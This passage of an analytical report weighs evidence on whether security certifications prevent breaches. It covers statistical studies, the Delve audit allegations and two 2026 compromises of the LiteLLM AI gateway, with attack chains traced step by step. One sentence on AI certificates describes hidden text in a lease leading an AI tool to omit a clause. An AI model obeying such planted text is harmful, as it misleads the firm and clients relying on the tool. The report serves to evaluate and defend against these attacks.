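- uncertified: 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.82 per cent.

Even if the certificate were worthless, certified firms would make 79 per cent fewer claims, almost the published figure, if careless firms had ten times the risk of careful ones and nearly all certified firms were careful and nearly all others careless. If 70 per cent of certified firms and 30 per cent of the others were careful, the gap would shrink to 49 per cent. Selection probably explains a good part of the British result, but it would have to be very strong to explain all of it.

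The insurer could reduce the uncertainty by looking separately at firms that certified because a contract required it, since their certification is weaker evidence of how careful they were beforehand. If their claims fell after certification but the claims of similar firms without such contracts did not, the case for the scheme would be much stronger.

Even then, the result would not automatically apply to ISO/IEC 27001, under which companies choose their own controls. DSIT surveyed 53 organisations that had ISO/IEC 27001 certificates but not Cyber Essentials, and 42 per cent said they met only some of the Cyber Essentials controls.

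### The Israeli study of security controls

Gandal and colleagues tried to address the timing problem with a statistical method called an instrumental variable. Their data come from an official Israeli survey conducted in 2020 and 2021. The selected companies were legally required to answer, and 81 per cent did. Respondents reported which of 20 security measures they used and whether they had needed to handle a cyberattack in the previous 12 months.

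In a straightforward comparison, each additional security measure was associated with a 2.3 percentage point higher chance of an incident, even after adjusting for company size, industry and internet use. This is probably because firms bought protection after an attack or because they expected one.

An instrumental variable is something that changes how many measures a firm has but is otherwise unrelated to whether it suffers an incident. Gandal and colleagues used a set of government security guidelines from June 2017, well before the incidents in the survey. Among the 993 firms that knew of the guidelines, they compared the 384 that said they had fully implemented them with the 609 that had not.

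The firms that implemented the guidelines had an average of 15.8 measures, compared with 14.7 for the others, and 42 per cent of them had an incident, compared with 49 per cent. If the additional measures account for the whole difference in incidents, each one reduces the chance of an incident by about

(49 − 42) / (15.8 − 14.7) ≈ 6.4 percentage points.

After adjusting for the firms' other characteristics, Gandal and colleagues estimate the reduction at 4.7 points. For large firms with high revenue, online sales and cloud services, they estimate that going from 13 measures to 18 lowers the chance of an incident from 81 to 58 per cent. Adopting all six basic measures, which include two-factor login, prompt updates and encryption, lowers it from 80 to 42 per cent.

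These estimates are imprecise. The 95 per cent confidence interval for one additional measure runs from about 10 points fewer incidents to 1 point more, so it narrowly includes zero (p = 0.09).

The raw figures show why the timing matters:

| Share of firms with an incident | Fully implemented the guidelines | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| All six basic measures | 47% | 65% |
| Not all six | 38% | 41% |

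Firms with all six measures had more incidents in both columns. But among these firms, those that had followed the guidelines had far fewer incidents than those that had not. Gandal and colleagues infer that the firms that followed the guidelines had their protection in place earlier, while many of the others added it after an attack.

The method's weak point is its assumption that following the guidelines affects incidents only through the listed measures. Gandal and colleagues treat implementation as a sign of a vigilant company. But a vigilant company may also read its security alerts sooner or choose its suppliers more carefully, and the estimated effect of the listed measures would then include the benefit of those habits. They acknowledge a different problem, that some firms may have followed the guidelines because of an attack, and argue that this makes their estimate too low.

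The study also uses a broad definition of an incident, which includes attempts that the security team had to deal with, whether or not the attacker got in. Only about a tenth of the firms that handled an incident reported any harm, so the study can't show how many serious breaches the measures prevented.

It also measures the effect of controls rather than certification. If preparing for an audit led Larkfield to introduce two measures it would otherwise have lacked, the Israeli estimate would suggest about nine percentage points fewer incidents. If the auditors only confirmed measures Larkfield already had, the estimate would suggest no reduction. A 2022 study by Toftegaard is more directly relevant because it examined how ISO/IEC 27001 certification affected the technical security of Norwegian electricity grid operators. Gandal and colleagues describe its results as mixed.

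### Certificates without the routines

Researchers call it symbolic adoption when a company adopts a security measure to satisfy customers or regulators but changes little in its daily work. Angst and colleagues examined this in American hospitals in 2017, and Gandal and colleagues report that hospitals that invested more in security were also more likely to have had a breach. In an earlier hospital study, Kwon and Johnson separated investments made before a breach from those made afterwards, and found that hospitals that invested early were less likely to suffer a later breach. Part of the association between investment and breaches may therefore come from hospitals investing after a breach, but purchases that staff never used properly would produce the same pattern.

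German managers' opinions suggest that the certificate itself brings mainly commercial benefits. Mirtsch asked organisations that had adopted ISO/IEC 27001 to rate the results from 1 to 5:

| Benefit | Certified | Adopted without a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Lower risk of security breaches | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| Better reputation | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Higher sales | 2.8 | 1.8 |

Only the differences in reputation and sales were statistically significant. The groups were small, with about 15 certified organisations and 25 others, and managers may misjudge their own security. Still, if outside audits greatly improved security, certified organisations would probably give a higher score on the first line.

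Lenient auditors make symbolic adoption easier. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), Short, Toffel and Hugill analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at factories. Auditors reported fewer violations when one of them had visited the factory before, when the team had less training or experience, and when the factory, rather than its customer, paid for the audit. The last result fits the Gujarat experiment, but nobody assigned these auditors at random, so the factories that paid may have differed in other ways. The result on repeat visits is awkward for certification bodies, because an auditor who knows Larkfield well needs less time to understand its systems but may be readier to accept its explanations.

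South Korea's ISMS-P certification, which covers information security and personal data, follows the model of ISO/IEC 27001. According to The Asia Business Daily's *ISMS Reduced to "Formal Certification"... Hacking Surges After Yoon Administration's Simplification Policy*, a Democratic Party legislator presented figures in October 2025 showing that hacking incidents at private companies had tripled between the two previous governments, while damage at certified companies had risen sixteenfold.

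The legislator blamed a simplified form of certification with fewer on-site inspections. But the sixteenfold rise came before that system took effect, so it can't have been the cause. The figure also doesn't show the rate of damage among certified companies. A rise from one damaged company to sixteen would be sixteenfold, but its meaning would depend on how many companies held certificates in each period.

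The government accepted that paper compliance was a problem, and in April 2026 it announced an overhaul to close what the law firm Shin & Kim describes as a gap between "paper compliance and actual security". It had already decided to withdraw certificates after serious violations, such as leaking the personal data of more than 10 million people, according to The Asia Business Daily's *ISMS-P Certification to Be Revoked for Repeated or Major Personal Data Breaches*. The threat of withdrawal gives companies a stronger reason to keep up their routines, but withdrawals can also skew the data on certified firms. If breached companies lose their certificates, the companies still on the register will have a better record than certified companies really had, so a fair count has to use each company's status on the day of the breach.

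### What share prices measure

Two studies of share prices reached opposite conclusions about ISO/IEC 27001. Both used an event study, which compares how a share moved around a certain date with how it would normally have moved, given the market that day. Malliouris and Simpson (2019), in *The stock market impact of information security investments*, illustrate this with the outsourcing company Capita, one of whose subsidiaries renewed its Cyber Essentials certificate on 6 December 2017. From the previous year's prices, they expected Capita's shares to rise by 0.039 per cent that day. The shares rose by 0.787 per cent, so the "abnormal return" was

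0.787 − 0.039 = 0.748 per cent.

The studies average such figures over many companies:

| | Deane and colleagues | Malliouris and Simpson |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 111 announcements by companies on US exchanges, 2005 to 2015 | 76 certificates in 24 countries, mostly 2016 to 2018 |
| Date used | Public announcement | Award of the certificate |
| Period | Two days | Six days |
| Average abnormal return | +0.72% | −1.17% |
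| Direction | 62% positive | 70% negative |

Malliouris and Simpson suggest that American investors may react differently from those in less developed markets, and that investors may expect the standard's then 114 controls to cost more than they save. The choice of events probably matters too, because companies tend to issue a press release when they expect a good reception, whereas Malliouris and Simpson took their certificates from an accreditation register. Of these certificates, 58 belonged to subsidiaries. One subsidiary's certificate seems too minor to reduce a whole group's value by more than 1 per cent, so other news may have contributed to the fall.

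Deane and colleagues calculate that a 0.72 per cent rise would add $263 million to the value of the average company in their sample. This overstates the likely gain because a few very large companies raise the average value, while the largest third of companies gained only 0.40 per cent, which was not statistically significant. Özmen and colleagues describe two smaller studies, of 32 and 25 companies, that found no clear benefit.

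Neither result measures security, because a share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn. A certificate can raise that expectation by winning contracts or lower it by adding costs, even if the number of intrusions stays the same. For example, Malliouris and Simpson found an average gain of 1.06 per cent around 145 awards of the Cyber Essentials certificate, although some of their statistical tests did not confirm it. They point out that companies need the certificate to bid for certain government contracts. Shares in G4S, a security contractor that depends on such work, gained about 2 per cent on average around its awards.

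Investors also know little more than a buyer does about whether the company's staff close old accounts. Neither pair of results includes breaches after certification, and Malliouris and Simpson say their negative result does not imply that the controls are ineffective. The same limit applies to *ISO/IEC 27001* (Podrecca, 2023), which studied 143 American listed companies and concluded that investing in information security pays off financially.

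### The claim that no breached company was certified

PECB, which sells ISO/IEC 27001 training and certification, looked at companies that suffered the large data breaches of 2014 and 2015 and reported that none held a certificate at the time. It concluded that companies should get certified to reduce or eliminate breaches.

The share of comparable companies that were certified is missing. If hardly any large companies were certified, hardly any breached ones would be either. PECB counts 22,349 certified companies worldwide in 2013 and another 1,623 in 2014, but it doesn't say how many were large companies like those breached.

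The search by Deane and colleagues allows a rough guess for the United States. They found 124 usable announcements by listed companies in eleven years. With about 5,000 companies on the two main exchanges, that is around 2.5 per cent, though some certified companies will have made no announcement. If certification had no effect and ten such companies suffered a breach, the chance that none of them was certified would be

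(1 − 0.025)¹⁰ ≈ 0.78.

PECB would therefore get this result most of the time even if certification did nothing to prevent breaches. Finding no certified companies among ten breaches would be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level only if more than a quarter of comparable companies were certified.

PECB also says that the breached companies had implemented the standard poorly or not at all. This claim cannot be disproved, since PECB could blame any breach on poor implementation. Some of the companies had implemented the requirements without an outside audit and were still breached. PECB treats this as an argument for certification, but it could equally show that the standard gave them too little protection.

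### What data on AI certificates would have to show

None of these studies covers ISO/IEC 42001 or AIUC-1, so they give no breach rate for companies or agents certified under either. There has also been little time to collect such data. ISO/IEC 42001 dates from December 2023, and UiPath's AIUC-1 certificate, from March 2026, is less than a year old.

Another obstacle is sample size. A study could need some 1,800 firms to detect even a halving of serious intrusions, and the firms would have to agree on what to count. A law firm notices when ransomware locks its files, but it may never learn that hidden text in a lease made Larkfield's tool leave out a clause.

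AIUC is in a good position to collect evidence because it both tests and insures agents. Its claims record would not be enough to compare certified agents with uncertified ones, since companies qualify for the insurance by getting certified. But AIUC could check whether the agents that failed more of its attack scenarios later produced more claims. If they did, buyers would have a reason to ask for the test results as well as the certificate. If they didn't, AIUC would need to change its tests.

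## Incidents at certified AI companies

No one has collected breach rates for certified AI companies, so the evidence consists of individual incidents. One of the best-documented incidents involves LiteLLM, an AI gateway that connects other software to more than 100 language models. Programmers can download it free from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public library of software. Trend Micro (2026) counted 3.4 million downloads in one day in March.

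### The malicious packages of March 2026

By April 2025, LiteLLM had changed the ISO/IEC 27001 entry in its documentation from "in progress" to "certified". In March 2026, LiteLLM claimed on its website to have both ISO/IEC 27001 certification and a SOC 2 type 2 report, according to TechInformed. TechInformed also cites a TechCrunch report that Delve, a start-up whose software helps companies prepare for audits, had handled the earlier certification work.

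The attack on LiteLLM began with Trivy, a free security scanner. On 19 March, attackers published malicious versions of Trivy. They also changed the version labels that other projects use to fetch it, as Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* explains. LiteLLM ran Trivy in its release pipeline, the automated steps that test, scan and publish its software.

In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026) blame three weaknesses in that pipeline. All the steps shared one environment, so the scanner could read whatever the publishing step could. The publishing passwords were stored there permanently. LiteLLM had not pinned Trivy to a checked version, so the pipeline could pick up the malicious one. The attackers used the stolen passwords to put two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI on 24 March.

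These versions collected cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets from any machine that installed them. Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch, noticed because his computer froze. The attackers had added a file that ran every time Python started, even if the user never opened LiteLLM. The file started Python again, which ran the file again, until the machine had no memory left. Trend Micro thinks the theft would have gone unnoticed without this programming error.

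Accounts differ on how long the packages were available. Dholakia and Jaff say about 40 minutes, but NHS Digital (2026) gives 10:39 to 13:38 UTC, or about three hours. At 3.4 million downloads a day, there would have been roughly 95,000 downloads in the shorter period and 424,000 in the longer one. Many of those would have been older, harmless versions, so both figures are upper limits.

LiteLLM replaced its credentials and hired the security firm Mandiant to investigate. It also had a second firm, Veria Labs, check the previous 20 releases, which showed no signs of tampering. On 30 March it published a clean version from a rebuilt pipeline with isolated environments, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). The same day, Dholakia (2026) announced in *LiteLLM + Vanta* that the company would renew SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 with Vanta, a competitor of Delve, and look for independent auditors.

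### The allegations against Delve

Delve was already facing criticism for other reasons. On 19 March, the day of the Trivy compromise, an employee of a Delve client published a long accusation against the company under the pseudonym DeepDelver. The client was one of several hundred that had received an email saying their audit reports had leaked through a publicly accessible spreadsheet.

In *Delve*, DeepDelver (2026) alleges that the software came with prewritten evidence that clients could accept, including minutes of board meetings that had never taken place, a risk assessment with ten standard risks, and records of three simulated security incidents. Delve allegedly also wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions, which audit firms then approved without real checks. More than 99 per cent of clients are said to have used one of two firms over six months. DeepDelver admits that their own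 company adopted policies it knew to be inaccurate because it had no time to rewrite them. The writer therefore took part in the conduct they describe, though auditors are meant to catch such inaccuracies.

IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) describes an analysis of the leaked files in which 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports had nearly the same standard text, including the same grammatical errors. All 259 type 2 reports had identical conclusions, with the same word missing.

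Identical wording doesn't prove that nobody did the tests. Accountants use standard language in their opinions, and a typing error in a template will appear in every report based on it. Infinity Compliance (2026) describes the leaked files as drafts, which would make shared text even less surprising. The allegation that someone wrote the conclusions before the observation period ended is much more serious, because an auditor can't know how a control will operate during the rest of the period. To confirm it, an investigator would need the dates of the drafts and the auditors' working papers.

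The price is also suggestive. DeepDelver's company was first quoted $15,000 for SOC 2 alone but paid $6,000 for SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test. Even if both audits had been free, the testers would have earned

$6,000 ÷ 200 = $30 an hour.

In Gujarat, audits sold below the cost of honest work were a sign that auditors had skipped some of it. But Delve had raised $32 million from investors and may have sold at a loss to win customers. DeepDelver says the client received only an automated scan.

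Delve denies the allegations. It says it does not conduct audits, that independent licensed auditors issue the final reports, and that customers may bring their own auditor. It describes the evidence it is accused of inventing as standard templates. Infinity Compliance quotes Delve as saying "We have never signed an audit report". On 24 March, Delve offered its customers free repeat audits, penetration tests and copies of their auditors' engagement letters.

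This answers only part of the accusation, because DeepDelver alleges that auditors signed conclusions Delve had written, and Delve could have written them without signing a report. The offer of repeat audits is more useful. If independent auditors examined the same period and chose their own samples, their results would show how many of the original conclusions were accurate.

No court, regulator or accreditation body appears to have published a finding on whether the audits were genuine. Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* relays a report that the start-up programme Y Combinator asked Delve to leave, hours after DeepDelver published a second part that separately accused Delve of taking another company's code. An investor's decision to end a relationship does not show what happened in an audit. Captain Compliance also sells compliance services itself.

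According to Lema's *The gap in AICPA peer review for new CPA firms*, the AICPA, which sets the rules for SOC 2, issued a notice about allegations involving a compliance vendor. In it, the AICPA describes what would follow if the auditors had broken professional standards, without concluding that they did. Lema also notes that a new accounting firm can advertise its enrolment in peer review before any other firm has reviewed its work. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes new guidance for peer reviewers, prompted by the growing number of SOC 2 engagements.

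### Whether a real audit would have found the weakness

Commentators often link the Delve allegations to the LiteLLM malware, saying that a fake audit led to a breach. Supporting that account requires separate evidence that LiteLLM's audit was a sham and that a proper audit would have found the fault in the release pipeline.

On the first question, DeepDelver's general account does not establish what LiteLLM's own auditors did. The auditors' working papers would show who picked the samples and whether anyone examined them. The second question can be considered without that information, by looking at what a competent auditor would do at each stage of the certification cycle.

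The certificate's scope might have excluded the pipeline. LiteLLM says the attack did not affect its hosted service or official Docker image (a ready-to-run copy of the software) because neither depended on the malicious PyPI releases. A certificate for the hosted service alone could therefore have been accurate without covering the pipeline that failed. A careful certification body would still have asked how the company protected the software it gave away, since the same engineers presumably worked on both.

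At stage 1, the auditor would have read the risk assessment and the Statement of Applicability. Annex A of ISO/IEC 27001 includes controls on separating development from production and managing security in the technology supply chain. The auditor could have asked whether LiteLLM had considered that one of its own tools might turn malicious, but a sentence about "third-party software risk" would probably have been enough to pass.

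Stage 2 offered the best chance of finding the weaknesses. If the auditor had asked an engineer to show where the publishing passwords were kept and which steps could read them, the auditor would have seen two of the three within minutes. An auditor who spent the day on training records and former employees' accounts would have missed them. The third, the unpinned scanner, is harder to grade because ISO/IEC 27001 does not mention pinning. Unless LiteLLM's own policy required it, the auditor might have recorded only an opportunity for improvement.

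If the auditor had raised a major nonconformity, LiteLLM would have had to remove the cause before it received a certificate. Separate environments and short-lived credentials, which it adopted after the attack, would have been suitable corrective actions. A good audit could therefore have prevented this theft, though nobody can say how many competent auditors would have examined the relevant evidence.

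Surveillance audits could not have responded to the Trivy attack, because the malicious packages appeared only five days after the malicious scanner. An audit in an earlier year could have found the underlying weakness if the auditor had looked for it. An adversarial test would have depended less on the choice of sample. A tester could have replaced the scanner with a harmless program that tried to read the publishing passwords, and it would have succeeded.

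### A second compromise after a new report

LiteLLM soon reported a recertification that did not involve Delve. On 8 September 2026, its *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* announced that the recertification was complete and that an independent auditor had validated the report. The announcement does not name the auditor or give the audit's scope or period. It also does not mention ISO/IEC 27001, which had been part of the plan in March. LiteLLM's *Data Privacy and Security* now lists only SOC 2 type 2 under audits and certifications. Customers can get the report from the company's online trust centre.

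The next day, the cloud security company Wiz published serious flaws in the product. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) describes a scan of roughly 3,000 LiteLLM installations on the public internet. Of these, 9.6 per cent accepted a default master key or required no login. Another flaw let anyone open a session with a made-up access token. The installations belonged to LiteLLM's users, so an audit of how LiteLLM runs its own company could find nothing wrong even though customers were exposed.

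On 21 October, LiteLLM's pipeline published another malicious version. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces it to 27 May, when someone mistakenly put a configuration file in a public code repository. The file contained the master key to an internal tool that runs AI agents. Staff noticed quickly, removed the file from view and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key.

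On 10 October, 136 days later, an attacker used it. The agent tool held an access token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's account on GitHub, the site where the company keeps its code. The token had none of the limits a separate service account would have had, so the attacker gained control of every repository. The attacker then stole two engineers' tokens.

Some of LiteLLM's controls did work. The attacker first tried to change the release settings through the normal approval process and failed because few people could approve such a change. The attacker then used the owner's token to switch the restriction off, which was more conspicuous. Publishing a release also normally required approval from an account locked to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. Earlier that week, the company had relaxed this rule so that any two engineers could publish, and the attacker had two engineers' tokens.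 Jensen and Wang note that the owner's token would have let the attacker remove the rule anyway.

LiteLLM noticed the malicious release within about 80 minutes, though the intruder had been inside its systems for eleven days. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports Wiz's estimate of 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models stolen Amazon cloud credentials could reach. By 26 October, no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach. Australian police have charged two alleged members of TeamPCP, the group linked to the March attack, but the October attacker remains unidentified.

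When LiteLLM announced its SOC 2 report, the exposed key had been valid for 104 days. Whether the auditor should have found it depends on the period and systems the report covered. The period may have ended before 27 May, or the report may have excluded the agent tool, which Jensen and Wang call experimental.

If both were covered, the auditor still needed to pick the right record. Suppose LiteLLM had logged 25 security incidents and the auditor followed up 5 at random. The chance of choosing this one would be

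5 ÷ 25 = 20 per cent.

The auditor would then have had to ask about the key as well as the file, because removing the file from public view made the correction look complete. Trying the old key would have shown within a minute that it still worked. But no periodic audit could have been expected to catch an approval rule that changed a few days before the attack.

The two attacks had different entry points, but both succeeded because an intruder could reach a powerful, long-lived credential. After March, LiteLLM moved its publishing credentials to safer arrangements. A thorough corrective action would also have included a search for the same weakness in other systems, including new ones, just as Larkfield would have to search all its accounts, not only those the auditor sampled. On 30 October, LiteLLM publicly explained why its earlier hardening had not prevented the second attack. Since November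 it has signed releases without a stored key, and on 23 November it reported that the security firm Trail of Bits had helped to harden the software.

### What a single case can establish

LiteLLM's second compromise shows that a company can receive a new SOC 2 report while a key it has already identified as exposed still works. It also shows that such a report does not rule out a serious breach. The March compromise would disprove PECB's suggestion that ISO/IEC 27001 certification can eliminate breaches, but only if LiteLLM's certificate was genuine and covered the pipeline. If the audit was a sham, the case shows instead that buyers can mistake a worthless certificate for a real one.

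A single case cannot show how often such incidents happen at certified companies. Even if one breach were found among 100 certified companies chosen at random, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 0.03 to 5.4 per cent. LiteLLM was not chosen at random. Its case is known because millions of people use its software, the first attackers made a programming error, and the company published an unusually frank account of the second attack. An incident at a certified company with fewer users, more careful intruders or less candid managers might never appear in the news.

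To estimate how often certified companies are breached, a researcher would have to follow every company on a register of certified companies, including those with no breaches to report. For each breach, the researcher would also need to record whether the affected system was within the certificate's scope. For the LiteLLM breach in March 2026, this would not be possible until someone published the scope.
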